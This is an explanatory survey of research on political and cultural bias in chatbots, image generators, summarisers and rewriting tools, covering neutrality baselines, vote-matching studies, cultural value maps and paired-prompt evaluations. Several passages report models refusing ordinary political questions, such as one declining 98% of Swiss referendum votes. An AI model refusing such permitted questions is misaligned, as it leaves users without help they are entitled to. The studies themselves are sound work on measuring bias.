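# Ideological and cultural bias in chatbots, image generators, summarisers and rewriting tools

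## What counts as bias, and where it enters each tool

Ideological and cultural bias in generative AI is the tendency of systems that produce text or images to favour one political side or to treat one culture as the normal case. It takes a different form in each of four common tools. Chatbots answer questions and write to order, image generators make pictures from a written request, summarisers shorten documents, and rewriting tools rephrase existing text. A single product often does all four jobs, and most of the text tools now use the same kind of program, a large language model, which has learned from a huge body of text to predict what comes next.

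A tool has an ideological slant when its output systematically favours one side of a political dispute. Cultural bias means treating one culture's norms as the default, or showing other cultures through stereotypes, errors or omission. The first is harder to notice because nothing labels the default. A request for "a living room" names no country, but the picture has to look like a room somewhere. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025), a test of image generators, found that requests without a country produced modern, American-looking results, while other countries were shown through surface signs such as flags. In *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) distinguish flattening from stereotyping. Flattening means using one narrow vocabulary for a culture whatever the topic, and it becomes stereotyping when that vocabulary consists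 of familiar clichés.

### Slant, error and chance

A chatbot that gives the wrong date for an election has made a factual error, but the error may not help any party. Slant doesn't require false statements. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) lists ways to mislead people with true statements that would pass a fact-check, such as leaving out key facts, picking convenient examples, or framing, which is the choice of words and emphasis that suggests how facts should be judged. Factual errors also amount to slant when they repeatedly favour the same side.

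Chance can also make a model look biased. Language models normally pick each word partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, point out that a model with no lean on average can still sometimes give a one-sided answer. A screenshot of one such answer is therefore very weak evidence that the model is biased.

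Researchers deal with this by repeating their tests. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) gave each model 239 policy statements in six wordings, under twelve different instructions, and repeated each combination thirty times, for a total of 2,160 answers per statement. Their stance score runs from −1 to 1, with scores near either end when the model kept answering the same way and near zero when it switched between agreeing and disagreeing. Tests of image generators also need repeated samples. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026), a study of gender in images of occupations, used 100 images per occupation and model, which gives a margin of error of about 9.8 percentage points, so 45 women in 100 images can't be distinguished from an even split.

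### Four tools and one news story

An invented news story helps show how the tools differ. In it, a town council votes seven to four to turn an empty hotel into a centre for 200 asylum seekers. The local paper quotes a resident who fears longer waits at the doctor's surgery, a charity worker who wants families out of tents, a police officer who reports no rise in crime near a similar centre, and a nurse from Eritrea who has waited fourteen months for a decision on her claim.

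A chatbot develops its tendencies in stages, starting with the training text. The model learns to continue raw text, so it is more likely to produce common views and phrasings than rare ones. Ceron and colleagues sampled the openly published training data of three model families and found left-leaning documents between 1.66 and 6.29 times as common as right-leaning ones, although most documents had no political lean. Across eight policy issues, the stances in the data and the stances of the models correlated at 0.88 on average. This association is strong, but it rests on only eight issues and cannot show that changing the data would change the model.

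In post-training, the next stage, a company trains the model on example answers and on preferences between answers to shape how it responds to users. Since early 2024, Anthropic has trained its chatbot Claude on written character traits that include discussing politics fairly. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, argue that geopolitical bias begins at this stage. They tested versions of seven openly released models from before and after post-training, asking which of two countries had acted more justifiably in scenarios such as a downed aircraft. Before post-training, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 showed no detectable preference about China (−0.15 in log-odds, where zero is neutral). Afterwards, its score was +2.91, or odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour. Six of the seven models shifted in the direction expected given their developer's home country.

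The title of that paper overstates what the experiment shows. Six out of seven could be chance (the authors' test gives p = 0.125), only Qwen ended up strongly pro-China, and the authors concede that the earlier versions may have leanings that a multiple-choice question doesn't reveal. The results also contradict Ceron and colleagues less directly than they seem to. One team studied mostly domestic policy and the other studied disputes between states, and Ceron and colleagues also found the post-training data more lopsided than the raw text. Training on raw text and post-training can both plausibly add slant, in proportions that may differ by topic.

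The last layer is the system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives a model before the user's conversation begins. The company can rewrite it without retraining the model. Good intentions at any of these layers do not guarantee an unbiased result. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) found that the systems of two developers that declare neutrality still treated the two political sides unequally.

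In the asylum story, the chatbot would show slant if it served two users with opposite requests unequally. A user who asks for a letter to the council supporting the centre gets five specific arguments, while a user who asks for a letter opposing it gets two vague paragraphs and a reminder to be compassionate. Either letter might look acceptable alone. Researchers call such requests paired prompts, and they call a tool even-handed if the two answers match in depth, effort and quality.

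Image generators learn from captioned images. A text encoder turns the words of a request into numbers. The main network then typically starts from random noise and removes it step by step until the picture fits those numbers. Many systems do this on a compressed version of the picture and expand it at the end. In *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, a survey of the research, Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026) find that bias can enter at each stage. The encoder may associate "doctor" with men. The main network can exaggerate what it learned. In one case they cite, "engineer" produced about 10% women, compared with 25% in the training set. Compression may discard details that were rare in the training images, such as particular skin tones or cultural objects.

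Commercial services add a step before all of these, called prompt rewriting. A language model expands or translates the user's request, and on the ordinary web page the user never sees the new version. Urman and colleagues isolated this step by giving original and rewritten requests to image models that do no rewriting of their own, with all other settings held constant. They traced cultural stereotypes to the rewriting itself. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025) similarly reports that far fewer demographic terms appeared at the text stage when the researchers removed the built-in system prompt from image models that rely on a language model.

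Someone illustrating the asylum story might type "asylum seekers arriving at a new centre". A picture of young men massed at a fence and one of a sunlit mother with a toddler would push the reader in opposite directions. A picture of people in dusty robes carrying bundles is a cultural stereotype, whichever side it helps. None of these pictures shows the Eritrean nurse, who might well own a suitcase and a winter coat. If the rewriting step had added the word "bundles" to the prompt, the user would have no way to find out.

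A summariser selects what to keep, compresses it and puts it into words. A language model does all three at once, but the faults are different enough to separate. Selection can produce inclusion bias, where some speakers, groups or viewpoints are left out more often than others. Compression strips qualifications, turning one resident's worry about the surgery into "residents fear". Wording brings in judgement, and *Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of how language models describe international conflicts, gives contrasting pairs such as "incident" and "massacre", or "may constitute violations" and "constitutes war crimes".

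Two one-line summaries of the asylum story could read "Council forces through migrant hotel despite fears for services" and "Council offers shelter to families living in tents". Both have some basis in the article, but both leave out the police officer, and "forces through" is a poor description of a seven-to-four vote.

A writer who uses a rewriting tool has already decided what to say, so the tool should change the wording but not the meaning. However, the model still favours likely phrasings. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, argue that this preference pulls text towards the norms of English-speaking, richer populations and can remove signs of the writer's region, culture or mood. They call the result homogenisation, the loss of differences between writers or cultures as their texts become more alike.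 Homogenisation need not favour any political side, which distinguishes it from directional shift, the average movement of a text's stance towards one side after an AI has rewritten it.

Suppose the resident drafts a letter that says, "I am against this centre. You can't get a doctor's appointment as it is." The tool returns, "While I recognise the importance of supporting vulnerable people, I have some concerns about local healthcare capacity." The draft's grammar was already fine. The tool has reduced opposition to concern, added a concession that was not in the draft, and removed the resident's plain voice. One such letter could be chance, but if the tool repeatedly weakens letters against the centre and not letters in favour, it has a directional shift.

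### Five baselines that cannot all hold

Every one of these verdicts relies on a baseline, the standard of "unbiased" against which someone compares the output. Five are in common use:

- Equal time gives each side the same space, or each group the same share of the pictures.
- Shares of public opinion give each view space in proportion to how many people hold it.
- Real-world facts or demographics ask whether the output matches the evidence, such as crime figures or workforce statistics.
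- Fidelity to the source asks whether a summary or rewrite keeps what the original contained, in the original's proportions.
- Acceptability asks people on both sides whether they approve of the result.

These standards soon conflict. Suppose 70% of the town opposes the centre, while the newspaper gives opponents 40% of its quoted words. A summary would give opponents half the space under the equal-time rule, 70% if it matched public opinion, and 40% if it were faithful to the newspaper, and it can't do all three. On the factual baseline, the police officer's evidence belongs in the text even though it helps only one side.

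For images the conflict is plain arithmetic. Take an occupation in which 30% of workers are women:

| Women in the images | Against equal shares (50%) | Against the workforce (30%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 points too few | 20 points too few |
| 30% | 20 points too few | No gap |
| 50% | No gap | 20 points too many |

A set of images with 10% women has too few by either standard, equal shares (50%) or the workforce (30%). A set with 40% would have 10 points too few by the first and 10 too many by the second. Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, conclude that nobody should call a set of images simply "fair", and their tool makes the user declare a target before it generates anything. They measure the distance from that target by adding up the squared differences between observed and intended shares. By that formula, the images with 10% women score 0.32 against equal shares,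 four times their score of 0.08 against the workforce.

Researchers who use the real world as the baseline still have to choose which part of it to use. *Newer Is Not Fairer* compares pictures of cleaners with a US workforce figure of 46% women. That figure averages janitors and building cleaners, about 29% of whom are women, with maids and housekeeping cleaners, about 89% of whom are. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) compared the same images with US and global labour data and got different gaps. Smith and colleagues complain that most studies name an ideal and measure the distance to it without saying how large a gap is acceptable, so no result could count as a pass. Researchers have even less agreement on how to measure cultural bias. Elsharif, Alzubaidi and Agus (2025), in *Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Models*, reviewed 58 studies and found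 no standard method.

Acceptability is the most recent of the five baselines to get a large test. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, define the neutral answer as the one with "maximum equal approval". They first discard any answer if another has higher approval from one side and no lower approval from the other. From those left, they choose the answer with the smallest gap in approval between the sides. They object that AI companies' definitions of political bias consider only the American liberal–conservative divide, whereas theirs works for any dispute with identifiable sides.

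In one study, 7,434 Americans rated AI answers on 20 divisive issues on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 was the midpoint and 0.75 meant "agree". Answers that OpenAI's GPT wrote from a conservative viewpoint scored 0.74 with the conservative side and 0.48 with the liberal side, while answers from a liberal viewpoint scored 0.47 and 0.75. GPT's ordinary answers scored 0.60 and 0.72. A balanced answer, with one short paragraph for each side, scored 0.68 and 0.69, so on average equal space won mild and nearly equal approval from both sides. This did not hold on abortion, where conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for an answer on their own side, apparently because they objected to seeing the other case made at all.

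### Whether neutrality is possible

Fisher and colleagues hold that full political neutrality is impossible, in AI or anywhere else. The midpoint between left and right isn't neutral, since moderation is a political position too. Nor is silence, because inaction favours whichever side is already stronger. A chatbot that declines to discuss the asylum centre, for example, leaves the council's majority unchallenged. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) draws a related argument from the philosopher John Rawls, who distinguished neutrality of procedure, of aim and of effect. Rawls thought the three could not all be achieved together, and that neutrality of effect was impossible because any lasting institution sways the society around it. Ceron and colleagues add that, at the extreme, giving every opinion an equal chance would mean including defences of Nazism.

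Fisher and colleagues still propose eight ways to approximate neutrality, drawing on the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that it comes in degrees. For example, a system might refuse a question, present all reasonable views, label its own leanings, or answer every user alike, and a market of differently slanted systems might balance out. Each approach has drawbacks. Refusal can keep a minority group from learning its rights, and presenting all views can make a weak claim seem as credible as a strong one.

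Others treat neutrality as an ordinary working duty. Stray's model is Wikipedia, whose policy is for editors to find out by trying whether the parties to a dispute can agree that an article presents their views accurately. Larry Sanger, a co-founder of Wikipedia, grants that perfect neutrality is practically impossible but defends a "good enough" professional standard. Anthropic likewise wants Claude to keep unsolicited political opinions to itself, as most professionals who deal with the public do, though it concedes that its broader approach to ethics is "not fully neutral". The case for such a duty rests largely on scale. Sourati and colleagues warn that millions of people receive the same suggestions from the same few models. Stray and colleagues think a society needs some widely used AIs that both sides trust, though they do not ask every AI to be neutral.

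Tech Policy Press' *Dutch Warning on Chatbots Echoes Trump Attacks on Woke AI* raises the question of why a chatbot should meet a stricter standard than a partisan newspaper, in response to a Dutch regulator's objections to chatbots' voting advice. One answer is that newspaper readers usually know their paper's politics, while a general-purpose assistant comes with no notice of its leanings. This supports disclosing those leanings as much as it supports requiring neutrality.

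The two camps are closer than their titles suggest, since both accept that perfection is impossible. They disagree about whether an approximation is definite enough to hold a company to. The survey by Stray and colleagues is decent evidence that it can be, at least for American disputes about values with two recognisable sides. On each of the 20 issues, at least one answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. It is harder to decide which positions should count as sides. Stray would count those that many people hold, or perhaps those with consequences for many people. The choice matters because a poll of the town's voters could find an answer about the asylum centre that supporters and opponents approve of equally, without anyone having asked the nurse.

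## Questionnaires and vote-matching tests of chatbots

Most studies of chatbots' politics have used questionnaires. A researcher gives the model a statement, such as "The top income tax rate should be increased", tells it to choose one of a few fixed answers, and converts the answers into numbers. Some tests add these numbers up into a position on a political map. The Political Compass, for example, has 62 statements and two scales, an economic one from left to right and a social one from libertarian to authoritarian. Vote matching instead compares the model's answers with the recorded positions of real parties. Election websites such as Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, which people used over 26 million times for the 2025 federal election, compare voters' answers with party positions in the same way.

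### Vote matching step by step

Suppose two parties have voted on five motions, and a researcher asks a chatbot to vote on the same five:

| Motion | Party A | Party B | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the top rate of income tax | For | Against | For |
| Cap rents on new leases | For | Against | For |
| Return to nuclear power | Against | For | Against |
| Set a speed limit on all motorways | For | Against | Against |
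| Use facial recognition at stations | Against | For | No answer |

The chatbot matches Party A on the first three of the five motions (60%) and Party B only on the speed limit (20%). The missing answer counts here as a mismatch with both parties. If the researcher drops that motion instead, the scores become 75% and 25%.

Suppose slightly rewording the rent motion changes the chatbot's answer from "for" to "against". Each party then has two matches out of five, and the 40-point lean disappears. In a test with 2,701 motions, the same change would move each party's score by less than 0.05 percentage points.

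Adding more motions doesn't correct for a chatbot's tendency to vote no. If Party A opposed 40% of the motions and Party B opposed 60%, a chatbot that voted against everything would score 40% agreement with Party A and 60% with Party B, so it would look like a supporter of Party B.

### Which way the models lean

In *Political Bias in Large Language Models*, Kurtulus and Kruspe compared chatbots' answers with German parties' positions on the 38 statements of the 2025 Wahl-O-Mat, counting refusals as mismatches. They put each statement 100 times to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, DeepSeek's chat model and xAI's Grok 3 mini. All three leaned left. In German, GPT-3.5 Turbo matched the Greens on 84% of the statements, the Social Democrats on 76%, the centre-right CDU/CSU on 45% and the right-wing populist AfD on 26%. DeepSeek was closest to the Social Democrats (71%) and also matched the AfD on 26%.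 Grok, tested only in English, matched the Greens on 66% and the AfD on 11%, although xAI's leadership had said it wanted a less "woke" model. The models chose "neutral" more often than the parties did, which lowers their agreement with nearly every party, so the gaps between parties are more informative than the percentages themselves.

Thirty-eight statements is a small, hand-picked sample. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen, Burakowski and colleagues, 2026) instead used motions that parliaments had voted on over several years: 2,701 from the Netherlands, 10,584 from Norway and 2,480 from Spain. The researchers kept only the part of each motion that proposes action, because the preambles often argue for it. They told the models to vote for or against each motion, with the option to abstain on the Spanish ones. The models, most of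 them small and from 2023 and 2024, were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, two versions of Meta's Llama, small models from the Mistral, Falcon, Gemma and DeepSeek families, and two national models, NorskGPT and Águila.

In all three countries, the models' votes agreed most with those of left-wing and green parties and least with those of parties such as the PVV in the Netherlands, the Progress Party in Norway and Vox in Spain. Chen and colleagues also placed the models on two scales that political scientists use to rate European parties. One is an economic left–right scale, and the other is a cultural scale that runs from green and libertarian to traditional and nationalist. The team fitted a regression that predicts a party's two ratings from its votes, then applied it to the models' votes. In the Dutch results, the models scored about 4 to 6 on the economic scale, level with the centre-left.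 On the cultural scale they scored 5 to 6, whereas the Dutch progressive parties score 1 to 2. These Dutch scores don't support the paper's summary, which describes the models as culturally progressive in general.

A habit of voting "for" could produce some of this agreement, since it would favour the parties that back the most motions. It is a less likely explanation for the results of the team's swap test, which changed one detail of the input, the party named as the motion's author, and checked whether the output changed. Each party's score is the share of "for" votes when it was named, minus the share when no party was named. In all three countries, GPT-4o mini gave clearly less support to the same motions when they carried the name of a right-wing party. Llama 2, however, tended to become more supportive when any party was named.

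*Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models, including newer systems such as OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models took the Political Compass and two similar inventories, SapplyValues (46 statements) and 8Values (70 statements), ten times each. On the Political Compass, 96.3% of the models landed in the libertarian-left quarter.

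A model that the Political Compass places in the libertarian-left quarter may be socially progressive without holding any particular view on the power of the state. The test's social score had almost no correlation with the SapplyValues scale for authority (0.03), but a strong one with the SapplyValues scale for cultural progressivism (0.72). The economic scores of the three inventories correlated at above 0.9, so they seem to measure the same thing.

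Studies using other questions and models have found the same lean. In *Beyond Partisan Leaning*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2024) put American survey questions to 43 models from the United States, China, Europe and the Middle East, and most came out centre-left or left. In February and March 2026, Stephanie Brandl and colleagues tested models from the ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen families on statements from the tests that Danish voters use to compare candidates. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice*, all of them landed at the centre or left of it, near the Social Democrats and the green party The Alternative.

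In these studies, "left" is always relative to a country's parties or to a test's midpoint. Kurtulus and Kruspe point out that positions Americans would call centre-left are closer to the mainstream in Germany. A model that gives the same answers everywhere could still count as further left in one country than in another.

### Voting on bills and advising voters

Even within one country, the result depends on what the researcher asks. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave models two Swiss tests. The first was Smartvote, a questionnaire that most members of the Swiss parliament's lower house have also answered. All 66 models that took it clustered to the left of the parliament's average. Eight flagship models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20, generally agreed less with parties further to the right, with an average rank correlation of −0.77.

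The same eight models then voted on 48 federal referendums from 2021 to 2026, after reading the short summary in the official voters' booklet. This time, most models agreed more with centre and centre-right parties than with any others. They had been 4 points closer to the Social Democrats than to the centrist Die Mitte on the questionnaire, but were 22 points closer to Die Mitte on the referendums. A model's position on the questionnaire also didn't predict its direction on the referendums, though eight models are too few to settle that.

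Barmettler thinks the models may endorse progressive principles but reject concrete proposals when the costs are stated. Grok voted yes on only 3 of the 48 referendums and Mistral on 8, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. Because left-wing Swiss parties recommend change more often, a model that habitually votes no will agree with them less often even if it has no right-wing leaning, like the chatbot in the worked example that voted against everything. The other six models had no marked tendency to vote yes or no, so this habit can't account for the whole shift.

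The contrast in the paper's title is slightly overstated, because Smartvote also asks about specific policies, such as a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs. The result is still a serious problem for anyone who wants to infer from a model's left-leaning questionnaire answers that it would favour the left in a real decision.

Sakhawat and colleagues found a similar gap when they had their 26 models label 1,063 news articles on a scale from far left to far right, using media monitors' ratings as the reference. The models recognised far-left articles more accurately than far-right ones, but a model's questionnaire scores did not predict its errors. With only 26 models, the analysis could easily have missed a modest link.

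Voters who consult a chatbot usually want advice, not the chatbot's own opinions, and the two may lean in different directions. Brandl and colleagues built fictitious voters from the answers of real Danish candidates and asked chatbots which party each should choose. The advice was clearly skewed, but not simply to the left. The chatbots over-recommended the left-wing Red–Green Alliance, the centrist Moderates and the free-market Liberal Alliance, and some models never gave the Conservatives, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats as a first choice.

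Chatbots' voting advice can also lean to the right. Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash the policy preferences and priorities of 6,022 German survey respondents and asked it to recommend a party to each. They compared its recommendations with those of a standard formula that picks the party nearest to the voter, giving more weight to the issues the voter cares about. Gemini recommended the AfD about 1.5 times as often as the formula did, and hardly ever recommended the socialist party Die Linke or the BSW, which split from it. Most respondents would still have matched their own policy views more closely by following Gemini's advice. The benefit was larger for people with little formal education or interest in politics, which complicates the case for blanket warnings against asking chatbots about elections.

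### Placing a chatbot on a map of countries

Researchers test cultural bias in much the same way, using surveys of the public instead of party positions. Their main source is the World Values Survey, which has asked people in many countries the same questions over several decades. The social scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel condensed ten of its indicators, on topics such as God, abortion, trust and national pride, into a map with two axes. One axis runs from traditional to secular values. The other runs from "survival" values, which put economic and physical security first, to "self-expression" values such as tolerance, gender equality and participation. Researchers plot a model's answers to the ten questions as a point on the map and look at which countries are nearby.

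This work follows the approach of two early studies. Durmus and colleagues (2023) built the GlobalOpinionQA test from questions in the World Values Survey and Pew Research Center surveys. Tao and colleagues (2024) placed five of OpenAI's GPT models on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which plots countries by their cultural values, and found them close to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. The researchers attributed this to the mix of texts in the training data.

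Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the map test with twelve models, including some from China and one, AceGPT, built for Arabic. Ten models answered enough questions to get a position, and all ten fell in the self-expression half of the map, including Alibaba's Qwen models, even though they were trained on a lot of Chinese text. AceGPT got no position because it refused to answer the question about national pride. It might have offered the best test of whether training on another culture's texts moves a model towards that culture. All the questions were in English, so the study doesn't show whether the Chinese and Arabic models would answer differently in their own languages.

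Newer models' default answers also do not match a world average. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, asked GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.6-Plus and Gemini 3.6 Flash how "a population of adults" would divide over each question, and compared the results with survey data from 40 countries. With no country named, the models' positions were on average 0.49 to 0.62 units from a country's real one. Always guessing the centre of the map would have been more accurate than any of the four models, because the average country is only 0.40 units from it.

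### Answering as a person from a given country

One remedy is to tell the model whose values to represent. Tao and colleagues asked the GPT models to answer as an average human being from a named country, and the answers moved towards that country's values. They recommended this technique, now known as cultural prompting.

Naming the country works well on the newer models, at least as measured by distance on the map. When Daryani and colleagues did this, the average distance fell to between 0.15 units for Gemini and 0.24 for Qwen. The errors varied by country. Iran's was 0.09 and Thailand's was 0.40, and four of the five countries with the largest errors were in East and Southeast Asia.

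The models also tend to describe a country's values as they were some years ago. The survey round that best fitted their answers was on average 4.5 to 7 years older than the latest one, and stating the year in the request made almost no difference. In the ten countries whose values had moved steadily in one direction, the typical model reproduced only 45% to 68% of the movement. Values in six countries had reversed direction, and the four models reproduced the reversal in only 4 of 24 cases.

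Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, show that the wording of a request affects how closely a chatbot's answers match real survey answers. They put 101 survey questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B in four ways. One version named no country, one mentioned that the user came from a country, one told the model to answer as a person from there, and one asked it to predict how such a person would answer. Prediction worked best for three of the four models. With GPT-5.4, answering as a person from the country cut the gap to the real survey answers from 0.344 to 0.313, while predicting that person's answer cut it from 0.343 to 0.270. For Claude, each method cut the gap by only about 0.02.

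These gains look far smaller than those of Daryani and colleagues, at least partly because they were scored differently. Wedgwood and colleagues compared one answer per question with the spread of answers in a whole population. If 62% of a country says yes and 38% says no, even the best single answer is off by 0.38. Daryani and colleagues used an easier test. They asked for the full spread and then averaged ten questions into two coordinates on a map, so errors on different questions could cancel out.

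Wedgwood and colleagues saw the clearest improvement on religion, gender roles and attitudes to work, and little on trust in institutions or on democracy. The topics that improved most are those on which countries have the strongest reputations, so the models may be partly reproducing those reputations. Durmus and colleagues had already noticed that a model told to answer for another country could justify its answers with stereotypes. A model could be relying on stereotypes even if its survey totals are correct.

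### Whether forced answers can be trusted

All of these tests make the model pick from a list, and critics doubt that the picks mean much. The best-known critique is *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024). As Sakhawat and colleagues summarise it, a model's score on the Political Compass can change with small paraphrases and with how strictly the researcher insists on a listed answer. Khan and colleagues (2025) criticised the cultural tests on similar grounds. Nguyen and Ahmad report that Khan's team tested five leading models and found failures of stability, of extrapolation from one set of questions to others, and of steering towards a chosen culture.

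Nguyen and Ahmad then tried to measure how bad the instability is. They asked each question in thirty versions, which varied the tone of the instructions (neutral, friendly or combative) and the description of the imagined respondent. They also repeated one version ten times to capture chance. For each model and question they calculated

noise-to-signal ratio = (spread across repeats + spread across wordings) ÷ spread between models.

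The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of 117 cases (42%). Changing only the tone moved one Mistral model by 2.4 units on the map, about the distance between some countries, but hardly moved one of the Qwen models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer about the acceptability of homosexuality in 25 of 29 rewordings.

These numbers undermine attempts to rank models by culture. They are weaker evidence against the claim that the models as a group are culturally close to the West, because the "signal" in the formula is the difference between models, not between countries. If all the models gave nearly the same Western answer, the signal would shrink and the ratio would be poor, even though the shared lean was real.

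Chen and colleagues answered the critics by rerunning the Dutch and Norwegian parliamentary motions with five variations of the instructions, which added detail, reversed the order of the options, or replaced "for" and "against" with pairs such as "support" and "oppose". The smaller models changed a noticeable share of their votes, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini rarely did, but each model's overall pattern of agreement with the parties stayed almost the same. Sakhawat and colleagues gave seven models ten versions of the instructions and found that wording accounted for less than 2% of the variation in scores on the scales they report, while differences between the models accounted for over 90%.

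The two sides can both be right. Rewording can flip a single answer, as with the rent motion in the worked example, but over thousands of motions many such flips cancel out. A total from 2,701 votes is therefore steadier than one from ten survey questions can be. The reassuring tests also changed the instructions, not the statements. Sakhawat and colleagues deliberately left the statements alone because they considered a reworded questionnaire a different instrument. When Nguyen and Ahmad did reword a question, asking about "the role of God" instead of how important God is, its typical noise ratio was 1.45, compared with 0.95 for the original wording.

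Paraphrasing doesn't address the other half of the objection, that forced choice produces answers users never see. A model can vote the same way under every wording and still decline to take sides when asked an ordinary question. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of Barmettler's referendums when given only the short German summary, and 13% when given the whole booklet. In Nguyen and Ahmad's study, Llama 3.1 always refused the questions on homosexuality and abortion, which are among those that separate countries most sharply on the map. Researchers can use a questionnaire to find a stable tendency to prefer some answers over others, but they need tests with ordinary writing tasks to find out whether that tendency affects the letters and explanations people ask for.

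## Rated samples of chatbots' political writing

To test a model on ordinary writing tasks, researchers write a set of realistic requests, collect the model's free-form answers and have someone rate them. The rater may be a member of the public, a reporter or an AI judge, which is a language model that scores the output of other models. AI judges make large tests affordable, since few research budgets could pay people to read 100,000 essays.

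Choices made at each step can change the result. A model can fit both sides of an argument into an essay much more easily than into a single sentence. A rater who looks for equal effort may pass an answer that a rater looking for missing arguments would fail. In 2026 a newspaper and a team of academics tested OpenAI's models within a few months of each other. The newspaper found a heavy lean to the left, and the academics found mostly balanced text.

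### Paired prompts

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) presents an automated test that uses 1,350 pairs of prompts, covering 150 topics in American politics and nine types of task. Some prompts ask for a persuasive essay, some for the research behind a position, and some for a funny story with a political point.

The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, assesses whether the two answers in each pair are equally helpful. Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the technical description of the test, sets different standards for different tasks. Arguments need evidence and persuasive force, stories need originality and craft, and explanations need to be thorough, clear and accurate. The judge also rates each answer separately for refusal and for how much it acknowledges the opposing view.

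In November 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave even-handed answers to 97% of the pairs, xAI's Grok 4 to 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 to 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 94%, OpenAI's GPT-5 to 89% and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to 66%. Anthropic treats the top four as roughly level. Claude ran with its usual system prompt, which tells it to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one. The lack of a prompt may have lowered GPT-5's score by a few points, though Gemini still scored highest.

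None of the six is still its developer's newest model. Anthropic has continued to assess political bias in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, and the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has a section on it. In June 2026, Anthropic described the preceding pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as similar to earlier Claude models on "bias and integrity", a summary too broad to show whether even-handedness had risen or fallen.

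### Two letters about the asylum centre

The two letters from the asylum story can show how the scoring works. The letter supporting the centre had five specific arguments, while the letter opposing it had two vague paragraphs and a reminder to be compassionate.

The judge has to choose between three verdicts: the first answer is better, the second is better, or the two are similarly helpful. Instead of just recording the choice, the test uses the probability that the judge gives to each verdict. It does much the same for refusal and hedging, where the judge picks a point on a scale. With made-up probabilities, the result might look like this:

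| Check | Letter for the centre | Letter against | Result for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Better: 0.62 | Better: 0.03 | Similar: 0.35 |
| Refusal | 0.01 | 0.08 | Average: 0.045 |
| Heavy hedging | 0.04 | 0.56 | Average: 0.30 |

This pair scores 0.35 for even-handedness, so it fails the threshold of 0.5. The reminder to be compassionate doesn't count as a refusal, because the rubric treats caveats separately from compliance. Nearly all the hedging was in one letter, a difference that shows up only in the helpfulness check and not in the average for hedging.

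Five specific arguments against the centre might have raised "similar" to 0.9, and the pair would have passed. Two equally thin or equally inflammatory letters could also pass. The percentage of even-handed pairs also doesn't show which side a model favours. A model that failed a third of the pairs, always by treating conservatives worse, would get the same score as one that failed a third with its failures split evenly between the two sides.

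Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its answers, Sonnet 4.5 in 35%, Grok 4 in 34% and Llama 4 in 31%. Anthropic presents this as a sign of considering counterarguments. The percentages count answers rated 4 or 5 on a scale that runs from 1, for a clear and confident argument, to 5, for an answer with so much hedging that its position is hard to make out. A higher percentage may therefore not always be better, since someone who had asked for a persuasive letter might prefer an answer rated 1.

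### OpenAI's five axes

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) takes a different approach. Its test uses about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions of each: neutral, mildly liberal, mildly conservative, and an emotionally charged version from each side. On immigration, the charged conservative question begins "Our country is being invaded", while the charged liberal one complains of "racist border militarization". An AI judge, GPT-5 thinking, then scores the answers on five axes:

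- User invalidation means dismissing the user's viewpoint, for example by putting the user's words in scare quotes.
- User escalation means repeating the user's political stance in stronger terms.
- Personal political expression means presenting a political opinion as the model's own.
- Asymmetric coverage means emphasising one side when several legitimate views exist and the user hasn't asked for only one.
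- Political refusal means declining to answer without a valid reason.

The final score runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The older models GPT-4o and o3 scored up to 0.107 and 0.138, and the two GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Even the reference answers that OpenAI prepared as examples of objectivity didn't score zero, so it is hard to say how far the models are from the best achievable result.

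The models showed little bias by this measure on neutral and mildly slanted questions. They were less objective on charged questions, especially liberal ones. An overall average hides this difference between liberal and conservative questions, which is more relevant to ideological slant than the average is.

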